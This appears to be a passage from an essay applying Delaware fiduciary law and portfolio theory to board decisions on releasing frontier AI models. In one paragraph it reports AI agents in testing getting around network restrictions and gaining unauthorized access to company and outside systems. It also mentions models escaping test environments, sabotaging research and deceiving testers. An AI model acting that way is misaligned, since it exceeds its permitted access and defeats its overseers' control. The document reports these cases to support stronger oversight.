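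Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, agrees in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that courts cannot compel directors to serve diversified investors. But he thinks Laster went too far in suggesting that directors must consider only their own company. He argues that in practice they already take account of what their stockholders own. For example, many boards avoid buying unrelated businesses because diversified investors can spread their own risk and do not want a company to do it for them. He also cites *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, in which a parent company took nearly all of its subsidiary's profits as dividends because it wanted to invest the money elsewhere. The court upheld the dividends under the business judgment rule. Gordon concludes that directors may choose to avoid externalities if their stockholders accept this.

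That seems partly right, but diversified stockholders do not always want caution. Gordon notes that they encourage individual companies to take more risk, since one bankruptcy barely affects a large portfolio. They would want an AI developer to take risks with its own money and be careful only about harm that spreads beyond the company.

A company can also write a broader duty into its certificate of incorporation. Laster drafted sample clauses, including one that would keep a corporation out of any business whose externalities "benefit the corporation at the expense of the economy as a whole." Anthropic and OpenAI have instead changed their directors' duties by organizing as public benefit corporations.

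### Investors who own a bit of everything

The idea behind McRitchie's case predates it. Hawley and Williams (1997), in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism*, described a large shift in the ownership of American companies. By the 1990s, pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions held more than half the shares of the 1,000 largest corporations. In a later book, *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*, Hawley and Williams called these institutions "universal owners". Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, defined a universal owner as one that owns a representative cross section of everything it could invest in. Its long-term interests largely coincide with those of the economy.

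People often call the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, "universal owners". Together they are the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies, according to ProMarket (2022). *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* instead calls such firms "universal managers". The difference matters because a pension fund's members depend on the portfolio for their retirement, while a fund manager earns fees for running it.

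The legal scholar Madison Condon applied the theory to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). She argued that a fund owning both polluters and the companies that pollution damages should want to stop the damage at its source.

In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) made a narrower argument from portfolio theory. He argued that index funds gain little from improving one company's performance, so they should use their votes to reduce the risks that diversification cannot remove. If activist investors wanted a very large bank to take more risk, an index fund that owned shares in the bank might side with its cautious managers, because the bank's failure could damage all the fund's other holdings, as the crisis of 2007–09 showed. The risks Gordon proposes that funds address this way are climate change, financial instability and social instability. AI is not among them,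 but an AI accident that damaged the whole economy would fit his definition.

Gordon also explains why selling does not solve the problem. A fund that sells its oil shares still loses money if climate change damages the rest of its portfolio. In the same way, a pension fund that sold its stake in an AI developer would give up its vote but keep nearly all of the risk.

### What early release is worth to different owners

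Suppose that releasing a model early would add $200 billion to its developer's value but carry a 1% chance of a 30% fall in a $100 trillion stock market. The fall would cost investors $30 trillion, so the expected loss is $300 billion. Someone who owns 5% of every company can expect to gain $10 billion from the release and lose $15 billion from the risk, so she should want the developer to wait.

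An investor who owns 5% of the developer and nothing else sees the matter differently. If the release raises the company's value from $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion, her expected loss from a 1% chance of the crash is only $0.6 billion, even if the crash would wipe the company out.

| Investor | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net result | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 5% of every company | $10 billion | $15 billion | −$5 billion | 0.67% |
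| Owns 5% of the developer only | $10 billion | $0.6 billion | +$9.4 billion | 16.7% |

At any probability between 0.67% and 16.7%, the two investors disagree. After *McRitchie*, directors who follow the ordinary single-firm rule can approve the release relying on the second investor's figures. The size of the stake doesn't affect who is right, because an investor with a thousandth of every company would also lose on balance. The mix of holdings matters more, and a fund that held 5% of everything else but 7.5% of the developer would roughly break even.

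The example is simple, and more realistic assumptions could move the result in either direction. Some of the $200 billion would probably come from rival developers' customers. If the universal owner also owns the rivals and half of the gain comes from them, her gain falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. The theory is attractive for AI safety partly because an owner of all the competitors has little reason to care which of them releases first. Gordon would add that investors dislike risk they cannot diversify, so the danger is worse for them than a certain loss of $15 billion, the average in the example.

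But a useful model may also make many other companies more productive. If the release raised the value of the rest of the market by 0.1%, the owner of 5% of everything would gain another $5 billion and break even. She may also own shares in the developer's suppliers, such as chipmakers and data centers, and could lose money if AI companies slowed down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Owning the whole market therefore doesn't automatically give an investor reason to favor a delay. That depends on the size of the gains and losses.

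### Pension trustees and systemic risk

*McRitchie* does not prevent a pension trustee from making this calculation, and Laster's reasoning arguably supports doing so. A company's stockholders entrust its directors with the money they put into that company, but a pension fund's members entrust its trustees with the entire fund. If one holding damages the others, the loss falls on property that the trustees have a duty to protect.

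ERISA, the US federal law governing private-sector pension plans, requires trustees to act for the exclusive benefit of the plan's members. *Investor Fiduciary Duties in the Crosshairs* (Zuiker, Gary and Johnson, 2025) quotes the federal rule that trustees may not sacrifice returns or accept extra risk for goals unrelated to members' financial benefits. A trustee therefore could not accept lower returns simply to protect strangers from an AI accident. She has a much better case for opposing an early release that would probably cost her members money.

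Gordon argues more generally that reducing systemic risk serves the members' financial interests and therefore satisfies the exclusive-benefit rule. American administrations have disagreed about how strictly to read that rule. A November 2020 regulation required trustees to consider only economic factors, while an October 2021 proposal would have expressly permitted them to consider the economic effects of climate change. Gordon's argument should work under either approach because it rests on members' financial interests. According to C2ES's *Redefining Fiduciary Duty*, American interpretations of fiduciary duty still lag behind those in the European Union on long-term systemic risk.

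Whether trustees *must* act is less clear. Gordon thinks that pension managers who ignore systemic risk fall short of their objective. Zuiker and his co-authors, who advise or have served institutional investors, emphasize that trust law requires trustees to investigate facts relevant to their decisions and to treat different groups of members impartially. In *Varity v. Howe* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognized the need to preserve assets for future as well as present claims. A fund may have members aged 25 and 75, and the younger ones need an economy that still works in the 2060s.

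These duties give a trustee good reason to find out how an AI developer manages catastrophic risk and to record what she learned, but they do not require her to vote a particular way. *Varity* was not about systemic risk, and a member who sued over a trustee's inaction would struggle to show that one fund's vote would have changed anything. For now, there is a fairly strong case that trustees may press companies to reduce systemic risk, but support for the claim that they must do so comes mostly from scholars' arguments.

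Charitable endowments have somewhat more freedom. Zuiker and colleagues explain that an endowment's fiduciaries must also consider the charity's purposes when they invest. A foundation set up to prevent pandemics could reasonably ask whether a model would help someone start one, even if the answer made little difference to its returns.

### What investors could ask of AI developers

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues urged pension funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds to ask the AI developers they own shares in three questions: who inside the company can stop a model and who answers for approving it; which outsiders check the decision and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. Funds would publish the names of companies that failed to answer and vote accordingly. They would also ask these questions of companies,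 such as banks and hospitals, that use AI in important decisions.

The proposal includes a warning to trustees that once someone has named a risk in public, a trustee who ignored it cannot later say that nobody knew. People inside the industry have named this one. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His statement does not create liability by itself, but it would make it hard for a trustee to explain why she never asked about the risk. Three of the proposal's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in the outcome.

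In 2022 Meta stockholders proposed that the board report on whether the company's business practices threatened the returns of diversified shareholders. The board opposed this and three related proposals. Other stockholders could not have forced it to agree, because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes with only 13.6% of the equity.

### Why universal owners may do too little

Control of that sort is the first of three problems that Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, raises for people who expect index funds to fight climate change. He examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a global share index. Of those outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, 94% had insiders holding more than 20% of the shares. Many other polluters are private. Index funds face the same obstacle at AI developers, where they can ask questions but cannot outvote the people in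 charge. Zuckerberg controls Meta, a nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board.

Fund managers also have little incentive to try. If a manager charges 0.05% a year and saves its clients the $5 billion in the example, its revenue rises by about $2.5 million. To earn that, it would have to study AI risk and perhaps quarrel with an important company. Tallarita adds that large managers run dozens of funds whose interests conflict. Early release could help a manager's technology fund and hurt its whole-market fund. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that such efforts would leave diversified investors better off, given real-world frictions.

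Even a diligent universal owner would not take most of the people at risk into account. Tallarita found that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's population but provide only 8% of the revenues behind BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. A disaster that killed millions of people there might barely affect those funds. Gordon concedes that in rich countries a minority of people own most of the shares, and that even shareholders care about things other than their portfolios.

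Investors also give the distant future less weight than most experts on climate damage recommend. Tallarita puts the stock market's discount rate at 7% or more, compared with 1% to 3% for society. At 7%, $100 of damage in fifty years counts as about $3 today, whereas at 2% it counts as $37. The difference matters less for AI dangers that might arrive soon, because $100 of damage five years away counts as $71 at 7% and $91 at 2%.

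A more serious fault in the method is that it counts only investors' losses, which can't exceed the total value of their shares. In the example, a 1% chance of human extinction is therefore an expected loss of at most 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. By this measure, extinction is only a little over three times as bad as a 30% fall in the market, and a release that added $1.1 trillion to share prices would be worth the risk. US agencies value an average life at $10 million. At that value, a 1% chance of death for 340 million Americans alone is an expected loss of $34 trillion.

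Market prices are unlikely to correct the error. An investor who predicts a crash can profit from it, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end, so traders have little reason to work out the odds.

A steward could still use the universal owner's calculation as a warning. If a release would lose money for people who own the whole market, she needs to show that its benefits to everyone else are large enough to outweigh that loss. She learns very little from an expected gain for those owners about whether the release is safe enough for people whose lives are not reflected in share prices.

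## Smith v. Van Gorkom and the duty to decide on an informed basis

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for agreeing to sell their company, even though the price was well above the market's, because they had found out too little before they voted. No Delaware court has ruled on how much evidence a steward needs that a model is safe enough, but she has to look beyond share prices for that evidence.

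### Two hours at Trans Union

Trans Union leased railcars. It earned plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use all its tax credits, and in the summer of 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, began to think about selling it. He was nearly 65, the company's retirement age.

The finance chief, Donald Romans, had roughly calculated whether a buyer could borrow most of the purchase price and repay it from Trans Union's own cash. That looked very easy at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Romans had not tried to value the company. Van Gorkom settled on $55, had the controller check how much of the loan a buyer could repay within five years, and took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Within a week Pritzker was ready to pay it, and he wanted an answer by the evening of Sunday, September 21.

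Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on the Saturday without saying what it was for. An hour beforehand, he told his senior managers about the offer. Almost all of them opposed it, and Romans thought the price was too low. Van Gorkom then spoke to the directors for twenty minutes. He did not mention that he had suggested the $55 himself, or how he had arrived at it. Copies of the merger agreement came too late to study, and the directors had no written summary and no valuation of the company. Romans told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices, and nobody asked him why. A lawyer warned the directors that they might be sued if they refused the offer.

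After about two hours, the directors approved the sale for roughly $690 million. When Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, neither he nor any other director had read it.

The board had later chances to correct this. In October, with managers threatening to resign, the directors approved amendments that nobody had yet put in writing. They believed these would leave Trans Union free to look for a better offer. The text Pritzker delivered two days later let the company look, but the company could withdraw from his deal only if it had completed or signed a better one by February 10.

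In December the investment firm KKR offered $60 a share, subject to financing. KKR withdrew the offer within hours, after one of Trans Union's managers dropped out of the buying group, and Van Gorkom did not tell the board about it when they met that afternoon. General Electric's finance arm was prepared to pay $2 to $5 a share more than Pritzker but needed another 60 to 90 days, and Pritzker refused to wait. The directors reviewed the full history of the sale on January 26, 1981. By then they could not back out without risking a lawsuit from Pritzker. Stockholders approved the sale two weeks later.

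### The ruling and the dissents

The trial judge found for the directors, partly because they had considered the offer three times in four months. The Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. Nobody had accused the directors of dishonesty or self-dealing. Justice Horsey, writing for the majority, held that they had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them".

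The directors pointed out that $55 was 48% above the last market price. Justice Horsey replied that the premium proved little, because the directors believed the market undervalued the company and had nothing else to compare the price with. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on their officers' reports, but Van Gorkom's talk did not count as a report because he had not read the agreement he was describing.

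Horsey did not require a long meeting or an outside valuation, and he accepted that insiders often understand a business better than outsiders do. The directors could have learned where the $55 came from by asking Van Gorkom or Romans. Instead, they treated a figure for what a buyer could afford to borrow as evidence of what the company was worth. A board approving an AI model could easily make the same mistake, for example by treating test results showing that the model refuses dangerous requests from ordinary users as evidence that it would not sabotage its developer's research.

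Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints both dissents. Justice McNeilly wrote that the majority opinion "reads like an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury." The five inside directors had a combined 116 years at Trans Union, and the outside directors included four chief executives and a former business school dean. At meetings that July and August, the board had reviewed a five-year forecast and a consultants' study of every subsidiary, so its members could judge an offer quickly. Other buyers also had a chance to bid. Trans Union's bankers drew up a list of more than 150 candidates, and McNeilly noted that no firm offer beat Pritzker's.

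Experience does speed up good decisions, as McNeilly argued, but these directors' experience was in running Trans Union, and they had never before considered selling it. His argument would be even weaker for a frontier model, because nobody has long experience of a system more capable than any before it.

Van Gorkom can be applied to AI only by analogy. The case concerned a merger, which Delaware's corporation statute requires the board to approve, while no similar statute requires a board to vote on training or deploying a model. The only people at risk in the case were stockholders who might have sold their shares for too little.

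### How Delaware softened the penalty

The majority sent the case back for a hearing on what Trans Union's shares had been worth. If they had been worth more than the $55 merger price, the directors would owe the difference on about 12.7 million shares, or about $12.7 million for every dollar above $55. The parties settled, and according to Gallagher's *New Protection for Corporate Officers*, the buyer's generosity spared the directors from paying the whole sum themselves.

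The ruling alarmed boards. The price of directors' liability insurance rose sharply, and by 1986 the Delaware legislature had passed a statute permitting exculpation clauses, which nearly all large companies adopted. Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as the one case in which Delaware courts made directors without a conflict of interest pay for a breach of the duty of care, and calls it doubtful that a court would do so on the same facts today.

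Since August 2022 companies have also been able to exculpate senior officers, including the chief executive, but National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* explains that officers get narrower protection than directors. Officers who approve an AI model remain liable for damages in claims that belong to the company itself.

The legislature did not change the standard of conduct, so a director who votes on an agreement she has never seen still breaches her duty of care.

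### Judging the decision and not the result

The Trans Union directors wanted the court to consider what they had learned between September and January. Horsey refused and judged the September vote only by the information reasonably available at the time.

Trust law has the same rule. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, as enacted in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Reviewing compliance* (1995), courts judge a trustee's decision by the facts at the time, not by hindsight. The official comment states that "Trustees are not insurers." A trustee controls how she investigates and chooses, but not what markets do next. If courts judged her by results, she would avoid any investment whose failure people would notice, however good its prospects. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the medical example of a surgeon who can keep his death rate down by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

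The rule also applies when the outcome is good. Trans Union's directors lost even though stockholders received far more than the market price for their shares. Similarly, a steward who releases a model without reading the safety tests is careless even if only one such model in 200 is dangerous and hers does no harm. Another steward may read everything, delay the launch twice and still miss a flaw that nobody knew how to test for. Her model could then do terrible damage without her having breached any duty of care.

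### When nobody can learn from the failure

Courts don't judge care by outcomes, but people still learn to be careful from them. In *Van Gorkom*, the board's mistake cost money, and afterwards insurers raised their prices and lawyers told other boards what had gone wrong. This was possible because the loss was small enough for everyone to survive and for somebody to pay. After an irreparable public loss, there might be no other boards left to learn from the mistake.

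Until then, a record without catastrophe is weak evidence of care. Suppose a careful developer runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe with each release, a careless one runs a 1% risk, and an observer thinks a particular developer is equally likely to be either. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the chance that the developer is careful is only 52%, and after fifty it is 61%. A chief executive may cite the company's clean record, but most careless companies would have one too.

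Near misses are much more informative because they are more common. Suppose the careful developer has a serious near miss in 5% of its releases and the careless one in 30%. Ten releases without a near miss would then raise the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to about 95%. These figures are invented, and the calculation works only if the developer looks hard for near misses and reports them honestly, because a company that never looks will also have none on record.

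Recent experience suggests that searching for problems is worth the effort. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A board that asked only whether anything had gone badly wrong would not have learned of these incidents.

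If courts can't compensate people after a failure, somebody has to review the decision beforehand, and courts can sometimes do so. Alden Smith, the stockholder who sued in *Van Gorkom*, first asked a judge to block the Trans Union merger. The judge refused, the merger took effect a week later, and when Smith eventually won his appeal, the court ordered damages. Horsey compared the case with *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), in which a judge temporarily blocked the sale of a $480 million oil and gas business that the board had approved in a couple of hours, on a day and a half's notice. Exculpation clauses cover only damages, so they do not prevent orders blocking a deal.

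However, someone with a right to sue would have to hear about a dangerous model in time, and outsiders often learn of a release on the day it happens and may never hear about a training run. So the review will usually have to come from inside the company, or from an outside body the company has already given access.

### The value of waiting

Directors do not have to collect every possible fact before deciding. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, quote a 1989 Delaware ruling that how much information directors need is "itself a business judgment". They add that courts still check whether directors met some minimum, and they expect that minimum to rise as AI makes information easier to gather and analyze. But they warn that predictions are of little use where no relevant data exist. Anyone estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe lacks such data.

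A steward therefore has to weigh the benefits of learning more against the drawbacks. In the 1970s economists showed that ordinary cost-benefit calculations go wrong when one of the options is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that builds in a valley now can't undo it, so it gives up the chance to decide in ten years, when it will know more about what the valley is worth. That chance has a value of its own, which planners should count against building now. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

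Suppose a company gains 10 from releasing a model if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not, and there is a 0.5% chance that it is unsafe. The company could also test the model further before deciding, losing 1 from the delay, and release it only if it passed.

| Choice | Result if safe (99.5%) | Average result if unsafe (0.5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 10 | −1,000 | 4.95 |
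| Wait for a test that catches every unsafe model | 9 | −1 | 8.95 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of unsafe models | 9 | −501 | 6.45 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 9 | −1,001 | 3.95 |

A board should compare releasing now with waiting for a test, not only with never releasing. Releasing now has a positive expected value, so a board that compared it only with never releasing would approve it. But waiting for the perfect test is worth 4 more than releasing now, and waiting for even the test that misses half of unsafe models is worth 1.5 more.

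The advantage of waiting comes from irreversibility. If the company could withdraw an unsafe model at the first sign of trouble and lose only 10, releasing now would be worth 9.9, and waiting would be a mistake. This is why releasing early and fixing problems later usually makes sense for ordinary software, but not for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

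Even in this example, delay is not always worthwhile. A test that catches less than a fifth of unsafe models saves less than the 1 lost by waiting. If the risk is below 0.1%, the company should release immediately even if the perfect test is available. Releasing immediately would also be better if the company permanently scrapped every model that failed and the test that catches half of unsafe models also failed more than about 15% of safe ones. If the loss from waiting were 5 instead of 1, perhaps because the model would save many lives, even a perfect test would only break even.

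The same arithmetic gives a point at which to stop testing, which addresses the worry that there will always be another test to run and the delay will never end. A second round of testing that caught half of the remaining unsafe models would save 1.25, more than its cost of 1. A third such round would save only about 0.6, so the company should skip it. This assumes that each new test catches flaws the last one missed, but real tests may well miss the same flaws. If they do, the company should stop even sooner, unless it can find a different kind of test.

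The answer also depends on the size of the loss, the figure a steward knows least about. If an unsafe model would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, releasing now would be worth −40, and releasing after the test that catches half would be worth −16. The company should then withhold the model until it has a much better test.

If a rival is about to release a model with the same flaw, a company that waits may lose profits without saving anyone, unless it finds the flaw and warns the rival. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as the earlier example of AI halving the death rate showed. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends spending more to keep options open when a harm would be irreversible, but he points out that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. That is a good reason to estimate the losses from delay honestly, but the company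 should still count the value of what it might learn by waiting.

### What a decision record should contain

Trans Union's directors later claimed that they had approved the sale on condition that they could accept a better offer and give other bidders confidential information. Neither condition appeared in the minutes. The directors also never produced the agreement as it stood on the day of the vote, and Horsey inferred that it would not have helped them. He wanted "some credible contemporary evidence" that the directors had known what they were doing, though he did not expect a board to read every contract word for word.

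Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to write such a record before they act. It would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the step, and what happened afterwards. Together with Trans Union's mistakes and the arithmetic of waiting, their proposal suggests that a board's record for a training or release decision should contain:

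- the options the board considered, including a delay or a more limited release, and who set the deadline (Pritzker set Trans Union's, and the board never asked for more time);
- the safety evidence itself, who produced it, and when each decision-maker received it;
- where the main risk estimates came from, and what their authors were trying to measure;
- what remains unknown, what further testing could reveal, and what it would cost to wait for it;
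- the results the model had to achieve, written down before testing began, and any later changes to them;
- each serious objection, with a written answer and the name of anyone who overrode it;
- near misses since the last decision, and problems from earlier models that nobody has resolved;
- the point after which nobody can undo the step, who can stop it before then, and when they last used or tested that power;
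- the name of the person who made the decision, and the date;
- what happened next, added later without changing the earlier entries.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, some of which make the release hard to avoid. The record for each launch should therefore also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and whether to treat a strange incident as minor. A large training run needs its own record, since a dangerous system could do harm inside the company before anyone considers selling it.

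Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would read the whole record and the public would get a summary. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential, so that a junior researcher could object without risking her career. If something later went wrong, reviewers would check whether the company had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. A reasonable decision would pass that review even if it turned out badly.

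### The objection that records become ritual

People might fill in these records and then do whatever they had already planned. Trans Union's board, for example, held its most thorough meeting about the sale in January 1981, when the directors no longer had a realistic way out. The minutes describe a discussion "at great length" of everything that had happened since September, with lawyers present.

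Legal incentives can make the problem worse. In *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Michael Siebecker proposes a safe harbor for directors who seek expert help, adopt reasonable monitoring and document their deliberations. This would give them less reason to keep awkward facts out of writing. But directors who know that paperwork will protect them also have a reason to produce it even when it doesn't help them decide, much as boards selling a company now collect letters in which bankers say the price is fair.

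Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that organizations often adopt procedures that make them look responsible while making the real decisions as before, and that a company can log objections after it has made its choice. They also worry that people who face too much personal blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend. Their main safeguard is to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. They prefer this to counting how often someone stopped a project, because frequent stops could mean either alert supervisors or poor earlier work.

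That seems the right thing to count, although a company could inflate the number by recording trivial changes. An outside reviewer could check for this by picking a few decisions at random and asking the objectors whether anything important had changed. If a company had approved forty models and training runs and no objection had ever altered one, the reviewer should doubt that its records were doing much to improve its decisions, however complete they were.

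Even a half-hearted record has some use if the company must date and finish it before acting. Van Gorkom's managers opposed the Trans Union sale an hour before the board met, and the directors voted without hearing how strongly the managers objected. If Van Gorkom had been required to write down their objections and answer them, he could still have recommended the sale, but the directors would have known what to ask.

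## The Citigroup case and why courts defer to directors on risk

Trans Union's directors lost their case because they had learned too little before they voted. Citigroup's directors had a risk committee, financial experts and regular meetings, but the bank still lost billions of dollars on American mortgages. Stockholders sued, and in 2009 a Delaware court dismissed nearly all of their claims because misjudging a business risk is not necessarily a breach of duty.

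Judges have good reasons to be this lenient about business risk, but most of those reasons depend on who bears the loss, so they may not apply to frontier AI.

### Citigroup's bet on mortgages

Citigroup packaged subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, into pools and sold investors the right to the repayments. The stockholders said it had $55 billion at risk, including $43 billion in the portions of these pools that were first in line for repayment and so supposedly the safest. It had also promised some buyers that they could sell their investments back at the original price, so it could have to take back risk it had sold. On November 4, 2007, the bank estimated that it would write off another $8 billion to $11 billion. Ten weeks later it announced a further $18.1 billion for that quarter.

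The stockholders who sued included pension funds for public employees. Their complaint listed warnings they thought the directors had ignored. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the housing market showed signs of a bubble in its last stages. A year later Ameriquest, a large subprime lender, closed all 229 of its retail offices. In the summer of 2007 rating agencies downgraded mortgage bonds, and two Bear Stearns hedge funds went bankrupt. The stockholders also thought the directors should have been especially alert because Citigroup had already paid about $120 million over its dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

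Chancellor Chandler (2009) dismissed every claim about the mortgage losses in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. He allowed only one claim to proceed, about the multimillion-dollar package that the board gave Charles Prince, the chief executive, when he left. As in *McRitchie*, the ruling came before trial, so Chandler never decided whether the directors had managed the risk well.

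### Bad luck, bad judgment and bad faith

The stockholders argued that the directors had failed in their oversight duty, which is to set up a reporting system for central risks and respond to warnings. Earlier cases of this kind were about employees who broke the law. Citigroup's employees had made legal investments that lost money, and its risk committee had met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. Chandler concluded that the stockholders were really complaining about a bad business decision. Because Citigroup had an exculpation clause, they needed to show bad faith, for example that directors had knowingly neglected their duties. The newspaper columns about house prices fell far short of showing that.

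Chancellor Chandler thought judges could almost never determine afterwards whether directors had assessed a risk properly. A huge loss might mean that they had misjudged the odds, or that they had judged them correctly and been unlucky. People who know an outcome also tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. He also asked why, if directors were liable for failing to foresee the crash, they should not be liable for failing to profit by betting on it.

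A loss is still some evidence that the board was careless. Suppose half of all boards are careful and run a 1% risk of disaster, while the other half are careless and run a 3% risk. Three-quarters of the disasters will then happen under careless boards. A court that held every board liable after a disaster would usually be right, but a quarter of the boards it punished would have been careful.

Chandler wrote that "even catastrophic losses" are not in themselves evidence of misconduct. He meant losses to the company, but Citigroup's losses also affected taxpayers. By the time he ruled, the US government had put $45 billion of their money into the bank, and they were not parties to the case.

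Even if courts extended the ruling to an AI steward, she could not rely on it in every situation. The warnings at Citigroup were public signs of trouble in a market, whereas the most important warnings about a model usually come from the developer's own tests. Chandler also distinguished *McCall v. Scott*, in which a company had already been through an investigation and settlement over the same type of questionable billing. He found Citigroup's trouble over Enron too different from its mortgage losses to count as a similar warning. By analogy, if a model escaped its test environment and directors then approved a new one that escaped in the same way, they would have a weaker defense than Citigroup's directors had. The analogy is imperfect because *McCall* was about wrongdoing by people, and a worrying test result is not an offense.

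His distinction between business risk and lawbreaking also means that directors lose some protection whenever a legislature makes a safety measure mandatory. Skipping a safety test that no law requires is arguably a business judgment, but directors who knowingly let the company skip a required test breach their duty of loyalty.

### The reasons in *Joy v. North*

Judges and scholars often explain this deference with *Joy v. North*, a 1982 opinion by federal appeals judge Ralph Winter. According to Quimbee's summary, the bank Citytrust had lent more than $2.5 million to a company constructing an office building. Some of the loans were unsecured or exceeded federal limits. A stockholder sued, and the appeals court had to decide how far to trust a committee of directors to determine whether such a suit should continue.

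Winter gave three reasons for leaving business decisions alone:

- Stockholders choose to take the risk of bad business judgment when they buy shares.
- Courts are poor at reconstructing a decision years later. Executives often have to act quickly on incomplete information, and a reasoned decision can look like "a wild hunch" once everyone knows what happened.
- Larger profits usually come with larger risks, and stockholders can spread their money over many companies, so they do not want the law to make directors too cautious.

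The court then declined to defer, holding by two votes to one that the trial judge had to decide independently whether the suit served the bank's interests. Rothrock (1983), in *Special Litigation Committees and the Judicial Business Judgment Morass*, called the opinion ill-considered and predicted that it would draw judges into corporate decisions. Winter evidently thought the reasons for deference no longer applied when directors decided whether other directors should face a lawsuit.

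Another limit on deference applies when a deal can at best break even. Booth (2022), in *Everything I Know About the Bond Market*, traces this limit to *Litwin v. Allen*, a 1940 New York case that he says Winter followed. A bank bought $3 million of railroad bonds and gave the seller six months to buy them back at the same price. The bank would therefore bear any loss but gain nothing if the bonds rose, and the court held the directors liable for that reason. Booth accepts the rule but thinks the court misapplied it, since the bank had paid 100 for bonds that were trading at 105.50.

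If a developer released a dangerous model, many people who would never use it or benefit from it would bear the risk, much as the bank did in *Litwin*. But *Litwin* concerns deals that cannot benefit the company itself, so a profitable release would easily pass its test, however much it harmed others.

### Consent and diversification

The public has not agreed to bear the consequences of a developer's bad judgment. A defender of deference might answer that citizens consent through their governments, which could ban frontier models. But this consent is weak, because legislators may not have understood the risk and most of the world's people can't vote in the countries where the developers are.

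Even stockholders have consented to less than Winter suggests. Letsou (2001), in *Implications of Shareholder Diversification on Corporate Law and Organization*, argues that stockholders accept bad outcomes from good decisions, but not decisions that made no sense at the time. He also points out that patients who choose risky operations can still sue a careless surgeon. So stockholders' consent can't fully explain why courts are lenient with directors, and it doesn't explain leniency at all when the harm falls on the public.

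Letsou explains courts' deference to directors on risk by pointing to diversification. Since one failure barely affects a large portfolio, a diversified stockholder wants every company to take any bet that pays well on average, even if it frightens the people running the company. Letsou estimates that stockholders can typically diversify away 80% to 90% of the risk in a single project.

Directors would refuse many of these bets if they had to pay for the failures. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of earning $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, and a director owns 0.01% of the company. Her share of the average gain is $80,000. If a court might order her to pay for the $1 billion loss, she would be risking everything she owns for $80,000 and would sensibly vote no. Truth on the Market's *In Defense of Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* (2011) adds that managers are already more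 cautious than stockholders, because they usually have only one job and can't diversify it. Deference encourages them to take the risks that stockholders want.

For a risk that hits everyone, this argument counts against deference. Letsou says that diversified stockholders want managers to ignore risks peculiar to one company but to pay close attention to risks that move the whole market. The business judgment rule weakens managers' incentive to attend to market-wide risks, which he treats as a drawback to weigh against the benefit of bolder projects. With an AI catastrophe, that drawback is nearly all that matters. The people in charge also may not be too cautious to begin with. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant of risk. If they are, a founder with a large stake in her company needs no encouragement from the courts to take risks.

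### What judges can and cannot know

Winter's doubts about courts are harder to dismiss. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a stockholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the team would not install lights for night games, which he said would draw more people. The Illinois court declined to say whether the directors were right and called the question beyond its "jurisdiction and ability". Judges who won't assess the demand for night baseball might be even less willing to assess a model's ability to deceive its testers.

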